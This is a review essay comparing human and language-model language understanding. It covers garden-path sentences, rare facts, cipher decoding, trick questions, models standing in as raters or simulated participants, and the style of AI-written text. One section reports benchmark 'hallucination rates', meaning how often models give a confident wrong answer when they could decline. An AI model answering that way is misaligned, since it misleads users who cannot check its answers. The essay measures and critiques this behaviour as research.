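The people in the seven-structure study had a harder task than the models. They saw each word for 400 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100, and could not go back to reread it. After the sentence, they had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. The models received the whole sentence at once, with no time limit and with several worked examples in the prompt.

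This makes 28.3% a poor measure of how well people can understand these sentences. The problem is clearest for the interference sentences, where people got only 36.9% of the yes/no questions right, though guessing would get about half. Confusing the banker with the barber can't easily explain a score below chance, but missing answers and a habit of saying yes might.

In the dispute over simple statements, the original participants could look back at the text, so the comparison favoured people. Each side has accused the other of using a double standard. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) said in *Reply to Hu et al.* that different standards for people and models make the models look better than they are. Rakshit and colleagues complain that they make models look worse, and think models should be compared with people who can't reread, because we normally hear language only once and reread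 a text only when we have failed to understand it.

That argument is good for speech but weaker for writing. Readers normally go back when a written sentence gives them trouble, as Timkey and colleagues found when they tracked people's eyes on garden-path sentences. A model doesn't quite match either group of participants. As Ding explains, it computes its representation of each word once, when it reaches that word, and a later question can't change that representation. In this respect, it resembles someone who reads the statement only once. But it can still use all of those representations when it answers, while a person without the text has to rely on memory.

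Whether people should be able to reread the sentence depends on the purpose of the comparison. They should if the aim is to test whether a model can replace a careful reader, but not if it is to test whether the model misinterprets the same things as someone in a conversation. The two groups differed by 12 points, which is enough that researchers should state which comparison they are making.

Another approach is to make the task harder for the model. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into the sentences, so that the text began "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" In the sentence, the cocktail blended the bartender. Previous research had found that people under strain are more likely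 to replace an implausible meaning like this with a sensible one.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini changed in the same direction. When they had to do the sums, their accuracy fell more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, though o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 did about as badly when told to ignore the sums as when they had to do them, so their problem seems to have been the clutter in the text rather than the extra work.

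The researchers also ran the test on people. Without sums, people were 2.5 points less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and the gap grew to 6.4 points when they also had to do sums. However, only 14 of the 33 participants met the criteria for inclusion, too few for a statistical test. It is also unclear whether arithmetic uses up anything in a model that corresponds to human working memory.

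Models and people can give different results on the same task because people speak their answers and models write them. Ding's test of what models write after a garden path follows a 2006 experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, in which people completed the nurse sentence aloud. People added an object in 33.6% of their completions after a garden-path sentence and in 29.1% after the version with a comma. Most of the Llama and Qwen models instead added an object less often after the garden-path sentence. After reading a sentence without the comma, the models often left out commas too, and so wrote new garden-path sentences, which made up as much as 29% of their completions. The people were speaking, so they had no commas to leave out. When Ding excluded the models' garden-path completions, all 12 models showed the same pattern as people.

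### Judging a sentence and interpreting it

A model that can tell good sentences from bad ones may still misunderstand the good ones. Hwang (2026, *Acta Psychologica*) tested how well 10 models and 94 people could judge and understand sentences, using five kinds that leave something out. Two of these are gapping, which leaves out a verb, as in "Anna ordered soup and Ben salad", and sluicing, which leaves out most of a question, as in "Someone called, but I don't know who".

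Overall, the models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and possible interpretations from impossible ones. But they had trouble with less frequent kinds of sentences, including those with gapping and sluicing, where they often rejected grammatical sentences and accepted impossible interpretations. People made both distinctions clearly. Larger models judged grammaticality better, but neither size nor reasoning improved interpretation.

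Hwang takes this to show that current models lack competence in language. That is a strong conclusion to draw from mistakes on rare constructions, especially as the models got the distinctions right overall. It also rests on only 10 models and five kinds of sentence. But the finding about size and reasoning is important if it holds up, because it would mean that better grammaticality judgements don't guarantee better understanding.

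This result also seems to conflict with GPT-5's large gains from reasoning on garden-path sentences. The two may be compatible, because noticing that a sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted is a different problem from filling in a missing verb. GPT-5 is also only one model, and several others in the seven-structure study gained little or nothing from reasoning.

None of these studies reports results for the strongest models of late 2026. Outside researchers could run the same tests on those models, because comprehension questions, unlike string probabilities, work with any chatbot. They would need harder material, because GPT-5 already answers every kissing question correctly. They would also need an answer key that careful readers accept. Otherwise, the answers a stronger model still gets "wrong" on questions like those about the man and the deer may be sensible inferences.

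## How does the frequency of facts and wordings affect answers?

A reader can answer a comprehension question from the sentence itself, but answering "In what city was the poet Dante born?" requires already knowing the fact.

Whether a language model correctly answers "Where was Dante born?" may depend on how many training documents connect Dante with Florence, how common the wording of the question is, or how probable the text "Florence" is. These factors usually rise and fall together, since famous people appear in more documents and questions, and the answers to those questions are better known. Researchers therefore need experiments designed to separate them.

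### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched trivia questions with the training documents that could have supplied the answers. For the Dante question, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using a program that identified people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is rough, as the researchers found when they checked one document for each of 300 questions. 33% of those documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

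Accuracy rose steeply with the number of documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000. When fewer than five documents mentioned both Dante and Florence, for example, it made no difference how often the text mentioned either one alone.

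Rarity matters far more for factual questions than for grammar tests, because a model can apply a general rule to an unfamiliar verb but can't use a rule to work out where a poet was born.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, most of which the original model had also got wrong. The documents did affect accuracy, but because the experiment deleted all of them, it doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if only half had been deleted.

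To check whether questions about rare facts are harder for everyone, the researchers took questions that five people had answered and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But they could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so their scores measure reading rather than memory. When models were given the paragraph containing the answer, they showed the same trend as people. The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand. The comparison doesn't show whether people's own knowledge depends less on frequency than models' does, and most of us surely know more about Dante than about his forgotten contemporaries.

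Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is almost six million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, much too far to extend the trend with any confidence.

Giving the model three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a simple keyword search helped more. It improved accuracy at every frequency, and most of all for rare facts. But the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was rare. A model with a search tool can answer a question without having learned the fact, if someone has written the fact down and the tool finds it.

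### Rare facts in recent models

Newer models still have more knowledge of popular subjects than of less popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three models on 600 people, places and other entities. It measured popularity by the number of statements about each entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the table, "recalled" is the share of the known facts that the model produced, and "correct" is the share of the model's statements that were right.

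| | Low popularity | Middle | High popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recalled | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, correct | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recalled | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, correct | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recalled | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout, correct | 51% | 53% | 54% |

GPT-5.4 recalled less about obscure entities than about popular ones, but what it produced about them was nearly as accurate. Llama 4 Scout recalled so little about any entity that popularity hardly mattered.

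An entity's fame helps models with some facts about it more than others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models for the names of entities such as universities, museums and bridges, and for facts such as their founding dates. With more prominent entities, the models did much better on the names but only slightly better on the dates. This is probably because each fact needs enough mentions of its own, which fits the finding that documents about Dante don't help unless they also mention Florence.

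Models also seem to get rare and common facts wrong in different ways. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined how highly two small open models ranked the correct answer when they gave a confident wrong one. For well-known facts, the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth. For obscure facts, its median rank was 16 in a Qwen model and 42 in a Mistral model, and in about a third of Mistral's cases it was not in the top 100. A better prompt might bring out an answer that ranks fifth, but it is much less likely to help when the model gives the correct answer almost no probability.

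### Asking the same thing in other words

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses rewording to distinguish these two kinds of error. Researchers ask a question in several ways without adding information. If the model answers every version wrong, the error counts as a confabulation. If it gets the original wrong but at least one rewording right, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion, though psychologists use that term for something else.

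The rule for a semantic illusion is too easy to meet by guessing. A model that picked at random among four answers would get at least one of ten rewordings right about 94% of the time. A better rule would count how many rewordings the model gets right and compare that number with chance.

To test whether common wordings work better than rare ones, researchers have to vary how common the text is while keeping the problem equally difficult. Rewording a problem doesn't by itself show whether this is the case.

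### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, did this with tasks that have exactly one correct answer, so probability should not matter. They predicted that it would, because models learn mainly by predicting the next word. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| What varied | Task | Accuracy, common or likely | Accuracy, rare or unlikely |
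|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Decode a cipher | 51% | 13% |
| The answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| The text in the question | Encode a sentence in a cipher | 21% | 11% |
| The task | Translate into the usual or a rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "Well" becomes "Iqxx", and moving each letter back 12 places recovers it. GPT-4 decoded the text correctly about four times as often when the hidden text was a likely sentence as when it was an unlikely one.

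The size of the shift mattered too. When the shift was 13, which is over 100 times more common online than 12, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the shift was 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right lengths, and "not" is correct, but the rest is only plausible English.

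Suppose, for example, that a model has partly worked out the letters, and they favour the correct sentence over a similar one by 100 to 1. If the similar sentence is 1,000 times more common in text, a model that combines both kinds of evidence will favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. Combining evidence this way is sensible for reading bad handwriting but not for decoding a cipher, where the letters alone determine the answer. McCoy and colleagues describe their tasks as straightforward for people, although people might also notice a slip more easily when the answer is an ordinary sentence.

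A year later, they tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. These scores were much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers was no smaller in percentage points. On all four tasks where they varied the answer's probability, o1-preview also tended to write more reasoning before giving an unlikely answer.

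Rare tasks caused it less trouble. It was almost perfect at making acronyms from the first letters of words, which is common, and from the second letters, which is rare, though it used far more reasoning for the second letters. Differences in accuracy between common and rare versions reappeared when the researchers made some tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

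These results are two years old, and today's best models may well decode such ciphers without mistakes. If so, the effect of probability would no longer appear in their accuracy, but it might still appear in how much reasoning they use. McCoy and colleagues also suggested letting models run computer code, so that probability would not affect the decoding.

### A puzzle for people and models

The most direct comparison with people comes from a Dutch word game. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave people and models three clues to one word. One set of clues describes a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer.

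Nine native speakers took part, and three of them attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. They solved 54.0% on average. The best open-weight model reached 39.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69.9% without reasoning and 88.8% with it.

The researchers then checked which features of a puzzle correlated with success. They took word frequencies from a large collection of Dutch news. The table gives the correlations.

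| Feature of the puzzle | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the answer | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Number of meanings listed on Wikipedia | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Views of the Wikipedia pages | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Average frequency of the clues | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Length of the answer | −0.13 | −0.14 |

People and models both did better when the answer was a common word, and the frequency of the clues mattered less. McCoy and colleagues similarly found that the probability of the answer generally influenced GPT-4 more than the probability of the text in the question did.

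Noisier human scores could explain why the correlation is 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models even if frequency affected both equally, so the gap doesn't show that models depend more on frequency. The human score for each puzzle comes from only three attempts, while the models' score averages 27 models and settings, each with six orders of the clues. With 200 puzzles, correlations below about 0.14, including the models' figure for clue frequency, are hard to distinguish from zero.

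Unlike the cipher, the correlations also don't isolate the effect of a likely answer, because common words tend to have more meanings, and their meanings may be more familiar. The average also includes 21 open-weight models, most of them weak, so it is a poor guide to GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 95% of the puzzles that all three people had solved and 72.5% of those that none of them had.

### Familiar questions with a mistake in them

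Familiarity can also lead people to a wrong answer when they know the right one. People often say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah's Ark. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports the same effect with a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon.

The illusion disappears if the question mentions Nixon, who has nothing to do with the story, so a famous name isn't enough to cause it. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives another example, a question about Snoopy's comic strip. People are more likely to notice the mistake if the question calls Snoopy a mouse than if it calls him a cat, because a cat is more like a dog.

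Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave people and OpenAI models the same 50 new questions of this kind, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. People fell for the trick 64% of the time and GPT-3's davinci-003 version 72% of the time. As with some of the hard sentences, the more able models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, largely avoided mistakes that people still make.

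The human figure may overstate how often people fall for a true illusion. Each person answered one trick question, three mathematical puzzles and a question about whether they had used outside help. Nobody checked whether they knew that whales have no gills, so some may have answered wrongly because they didn't know this, not because they overlooked it. The same applies to the models.

People who answer "two" to the Moses question may still partly notice the error. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, 2025) reports three experiments that contradict the usual view that they have no sense of it. A similar test for a model would check whether it gives "two" a lower probability when the question names Moses than when it names Noah, even if "two" remains its answer.

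Models can take another shortcut based on familiarity when comparing two things. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) examines how models tend to choose the better-known option when asked, for instance, which of two things is larger. For most of the categories it tested, the better-known item was usually the larger one. For atoms this was true only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are the most familiar, so always choosing the better-known atom would be much less accurate than guessing.

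### How often do models guess?

A model that lacks a fact can say so or produce an answer anyway. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models answer anyway, using difficult factual questions in subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer.

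The rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

| Model | Guessing rate | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

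A rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Out of 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, and mostly declines the rest. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gets more right, but a user who can't check the answers may be better off with Gemini.

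Artificial Analysis gives no human rate for these questions, but the Dutch puzzles allow a small comparison. The better of the two people who attempted all 200 puzzles failed to solve 78, leaving 47 blank and answering 31 incorrectly, which is a guessing rate of 40% by the same formula. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve 25 and answered 18 of those incorrectly, a rate of 72%. It left the other seven blank only because it ran out of tokens while still searching. The comparison is limited because it includes only one person and because the prompt required the models to reply with a single word, which did little to encourage them to decline to answer.

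## Can a language model stand in for human speakers?

Collecting judgements from people is slow. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) notes that large sets of word ratings have taken 800 to 2,000 participants and 6 to 15 weeks. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o could rate 100,000 English words for about $35.

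Whether a language model can stand in for human speakers depends on what researchers use it for. The table lists four uses and what about the model has to match people for each.

| Use | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Rating materials before an experiment | people's average ratings, for items like those in the experiment |
| Replacing participants | the effect of whatever the experiment changes, and the variation between people |
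| Supplying text as a sample of human language | how often words and constructions occur |
| Serving as a theory of the speaker | how people produce and understand language, as well as what they say |

### Rating words and metaphors

Before an experiment, psycholinguists often ask a separate group of people to rate the materials. They use these ratings, called norms, to check, for example, that the sentences in two conditions are equally plausible. In 2024, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested whether language models could provide plausibility ratings instead. GPT-4's judgements correlated highly with people's, but were good enough only for coarse distinctions. This limits their use, because checking that two sentences are equally plausible requires fine distinctions.

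Mangiaterra and colleagues extended the idea to metaphors. They gave three OpenAI models the instructions that people had received in earlier studies and asked for ratings of 687 metaphors, 469 in Italian and 218 in English. They also averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. For the familiarity of "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5 Turbo assigned probabilities of 0.037 to a rating of 1, 0.768 to 2 and 0.195 to 3. The weighted average is 2.158, which is more precise than a rating of 2.

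The table shows how well the models' ratings correlated with people's. Imageability is how easily a phrase calls up a mental picture.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility, English | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Familiarity, English | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity, Italian | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Imageability, English | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Imageability, Italian | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

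Another test is whether the models' ratings predict the same responses in people as human ratings do. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings were almost as good as human ratings at predicting how quickly people decided that a metaphor made sense. They also predicted the N400, a brain response, over the middle and back of the scalp, but not over the front, where human ratings did. None of the models' imageability ratings predicted the N400, although human ratings did in the simpler of two analyses.

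The models tended to underestimate how familiar common metaphors are, as if a metaphor could never be as familiar as a literal sentence. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings also matched people's less well for metaphors about physical likeness, such as "Some singers are nightingales" (0.60), than for psychological ones, such as "Parents are shields" (0.77). Mangiaterra and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' lack of perceptual experience, but it could also be due to chance, since there were only 62 metaphors of each kind.

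When the researchers repeated the ratings through OpenAI's programming interface, with the randomness set to its minimum, the two sets correlated at 0.97 or higher. At that setting, the models should give nearly the same answers twice, right or wrong, so the high correlations don't show that the ratings are accurate. On the ChatGPT website, where users can't turn down the randomness, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91. Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that GPT models can validly replace or augment human raters, which seems too strong a claim for imageability in English.

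### Checking ratings against a human sample

A correlation of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two groups of people agree with each other. Conde and colleagues compared two existing collections of human familiarity ratings for 2,545 English words and found a correlation of 0.80. With the best prompts, GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.79 with one and 0.82 with the other, so the model agreed with each collection about as well as the collections agreed with each other.

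Small choices affected this result. Leaving out the colon and quotation marks around the word lowered the correlation by 0.12, and weighting answers by probability raised it by up to 0.10. Researchers can't use this weighting with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's interface doesn't provide the probabilities. More capable models aren't necessarily better raters. Conde and colleagues, for example, got worse results from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o. The role assigned in a prompt can also affect ratings, as it did when GPT-4o rated grammaticality as different kinds of linguist.

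GPT-4o mini's training data may also have included the human ratings, since both collections are older than the model. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend collecting new ratings for a sample of items and comparing the model's estimates with those. They suggest starting with about 12 raters and adding more until the average ratings have a reliability of at least 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. At 0.8, even perfect estimates would be expected to correlate with the human ratings at only √0.8, or about 0.89.

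A standard formula gives the number of extra raters. To get from a reliability of r to 0.8, multiply the number of raters by

0.8 × (1 − r) / (0.2 × r)

If 12 people produce a reliability of 0.6, a researcher needs 2.67 times as many, or 32 people. The guide's example gives about 19 because of an arithmetic mistake, so a researcher who followed it would stop too early.

Conde and colleagues advise using model ratings only to supplement human ones, and not relying on them for items that no person has rated. Yet the last step of their method is to have the model rate new words that have no human ratings. That step is defensible if the new words resemble those in the human sample, but riskier if the model makes systematic errors on some kinds of item. For instance, Sean Trott found in 2024 that GPT-4 rated words with opposite meanings as too similar. A high overall correlation with human ratings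 might not reveal such an error.

### Centaur and simulated participants

Having people check a sample of words saves work because the remaining words are much like the sample. Experiments are harder to check this way, because researchers usually run an experiment when they don't know the result, and the only way to check a simulated result is to run the experiment with people. Harding and colleagues made this argument in 2024, and it is hard to answer unless a model has already proved reliable on many other new experiments.

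Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to build such a model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) say that it can predict and simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They started with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, and trained the model to predict only the participant's choices.

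The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur gave the choices these people made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for cognitive models designed for particular tasks. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.) Centaur also beat Llama on experiments outside its training data, including a test of logical reasoning and a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets.

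In these tests, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices, so it may partly have been continuing a pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore had it complete three experiments with its own earlier choices as input instead. In one, where players repeatedly choose between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In another, some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever paid off last time, and Centaur's runs showed a similar mixture. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce differences between people, at least in that task.

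Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues list psycholinguistics among the subjects they still want to add, so we can't yet infer much from Centaur's success about experiments on language.

Other researchers soon challenged the claims. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed Centaur's instructions to see whether it followed them. According to summaries of the study, it kept giving its old answers even when told to choose option A. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found considerable differences between Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and those of people. Oh and Linzen want to give language models a more human-like memory for a similar reason.

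### When a small change reverses the meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur and three other models on moral judgements. They took 30 scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. After exclusions, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and the models rated both. Here are three of the scenarios, with average ratings before and after the change.

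| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Rewording the 30 scenarios changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini. Centaur's training on 10 million human choices therefore made almost no difference here. The models' correlations with people fell from between 0.97 and 0.99 on the original scenarios to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

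The correlations on the original scenarios were less impressive than they seemed, because people's average ratings for those scenarios were all either below −1.9 or above 2.3. A rule that gave +4 to every good deed and −4 to every bad one would correlate with those averages at 0.99, so a model could achieve a nearly perfect correlation just by telling good deeds from bad.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models don't simulate human psychology and that researchers shouldn't use them as participants. That is a broad conclusion to draw from four models and 30 scenarios. Some of the rewordings are odd, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, and people disagreed more about the reworded scenarios. More capable models may well distinguish "shame" from "shave". But results on the original scenarios didn't reveal the problem, and a better model could fail in the same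 way on a less obvious change.

### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether leaving out a comma makes sentences harder to understand. People and a model both rate four sentences, with and without the comma, from 1 (very hard) to 7 (very easy). The ratings are invented.

| | People, comma | People, no comma | Model, comma | Model, no comma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
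| Sentence 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Sentence 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Sentence 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sentence 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Across the eight ratings, the model's correlation with people is 0.96. Yet people rate the sentences one point harder without the comma, and the model shows no effect. The correlation is high because the four sentences differ from each other far more than the two versions of each sentence do. Even if the model rated every sentence half a point easier without the comma, the opposite of the human effect, the correlation would still be 0.91.

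Averages also hide differences between people. Sentence 2 without the comma has an average rating of 4. All ten participants could have given it a 4, or four could have given it a 7 and six a 2. The correlation is the same in both cases, but in the second, readers fall into two groups. This matters in research on language because speakers often disagree, as they did about "Gary still perhaps drives to work".

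Too little variation in a model's answers can also make weak results look strong. The result of a statistical test depends partly on how much individual answers vary. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, a difference of a tenth of a point can look statistically significant, though it would not among real people, whose answers vary more.

Asking one model the same question many times is no substitute for asking many people, because the model's answers vary much less. Schröder and colleagues asked each model ten times, and the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's ratings was below 0.3 for nearly all the original scenarios, compared with 1.0 to 2.4 for people. Conde and colleagues suggest that one answer from a model may be closer to an average of several people's answers than to one person's opinion. Some newer systems use data that might help them reflect differences between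 people. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model called Socrates learned from large surveys that include information about who gave each answer.

A researcher who wants to simulate participants should check whether the model matches people in both the difference between conditions and the spread of individual answers. The overall correlation can't replace either check.

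### AI-generated text as a sample of language

Linguists often study how people write by counting words and constructions in large collections of text. Text from a language model would be a poor substitute if the model wrote differently from people, even if every sentence was grammatical.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They added five small open models for comparison. They then looked for features that earlier research has linked to reading difficulty. Some examples from the models' own writing:

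| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Several nouns in a row | "class-time shutdown requirement" |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |

All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than people did. Most also put related words further apart and used more strings of nouns.

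For rare sequences and inanimate subjects, the comparison with people is limited to essays by American school students, chosen for their high marks. Professional writers probably also use more unusual word combinations than students do.

In a second comparison, which didn't depend on students, the researchers used a program to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes less common afterwards, there was probably a more ordinary way to say the same thing. Rare word pairs became less common in almost all the recent models' text. Translation programs tend to prefer common wordings, which could explain some of this drop but not all of it, because the text from the small Llama models changed much less.

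An earlier study of 11 models, *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts* (2025), also found that human text tends to have simpler sentence structure and more varied content. But the gap can change between model versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of the difficult features.

Clark and colleagues think the cause may be how companies train models for mathematics and programming. This training rewards correct answers, whether or not they are easy for people to read. If models are also pushed to use fewer tokens, dense wording becomes an advantage. In the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model, which is consistent with this explanation.

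To test the idea, they trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, and in most cases one was a token shorter, like "knew the answer was wrong" compared with "knew that the answer was wrong". The model earned a reward for a correct sentence and lost λ points for each token. In some runs, a second penalty of strength β kept it close to its original way of writing. In theory, if the shorter wording saves Δ tokens, this training should change the log odds of choosing it by

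λΔ / β

When λ is 0.1, β is 0.04 and the shorter wording saves one token, the log-odds of that wording rise by 2.5, which makes its odds about 12 times higher. Without the second penalty, only the length of training limits the change. In those runs, the model left out "that" over 98% of the time, even with the smallest length penalty, whereas people include or omit the word depending on the context.

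A model that loses points for length can be expected to write shorter sentences, but this one also began to drop "that" in phrases it hadn't practised, such as "sure that". Of four less similar constructions, only one changed ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only without the second penalty. The experiment shows that the proposed cause is possible, but not that it explains the style of Claude or GPT. Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers, so the claim that this text is harder to understand rests on earlier research into each feature.

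For now, linguists shouldn't use model-written text to estimate how often people use a construction, but it can still be useful as experimental material. For example, Leong and Linzen had GPT-4o write sentences for an invented verb, and it didn't matter whether people would have written the same ones.

### Is a language model a theory of the speaker?

Several critics think Centaur predicts people's choices without explaining them, much as tide tables predicted the tides long before Newton explained them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes that matching people's choices is a sign of thinking as they do. According to Schröder and colleagues, Bowers and his co-authors add that nobody knows how to extract a psychological theory from such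 a model.

*Not Even Wrong* also points out that the same method could fit any behaviour, human or not. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's choices only 35% of the time. This shows that the finished model is specific to people, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because training on the artificial player's choices would presumably have produced a model that predicted those instead.

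The same problem applies to using language models as theories of language. A model may assign human-like probabilities to sentences for reasons that have nothing to do with how people process them. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition also often dismiss language models as models only of performance (what a speaker says and understands), not of competence (the speaker's knowledge of the language).

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald think language models can provide evidence on major questions in linguistics, including how people learn and process language, but can't replace linguistic theory. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) makes a similar case for using models as artificial learners. He argues that it is too early to dismiss them as models of linguistic performance, and that researchers can narrow the range of plausible theories of learning by controlling what a model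 learns from and intervening in how it works. He adds that the evidence so far is tentative.

For example, in one experiment, models partly learned the construction in "a terrible five weeks" from training data that contained no examples of it. This result is informative even if the models don't work like children, because any learner that acquires a pattern without examples of it refutes the theory that no learner could.

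These experiments require models that researchers can train themselves, so the strongest closed models are of little use, even when they predict people's answers well.

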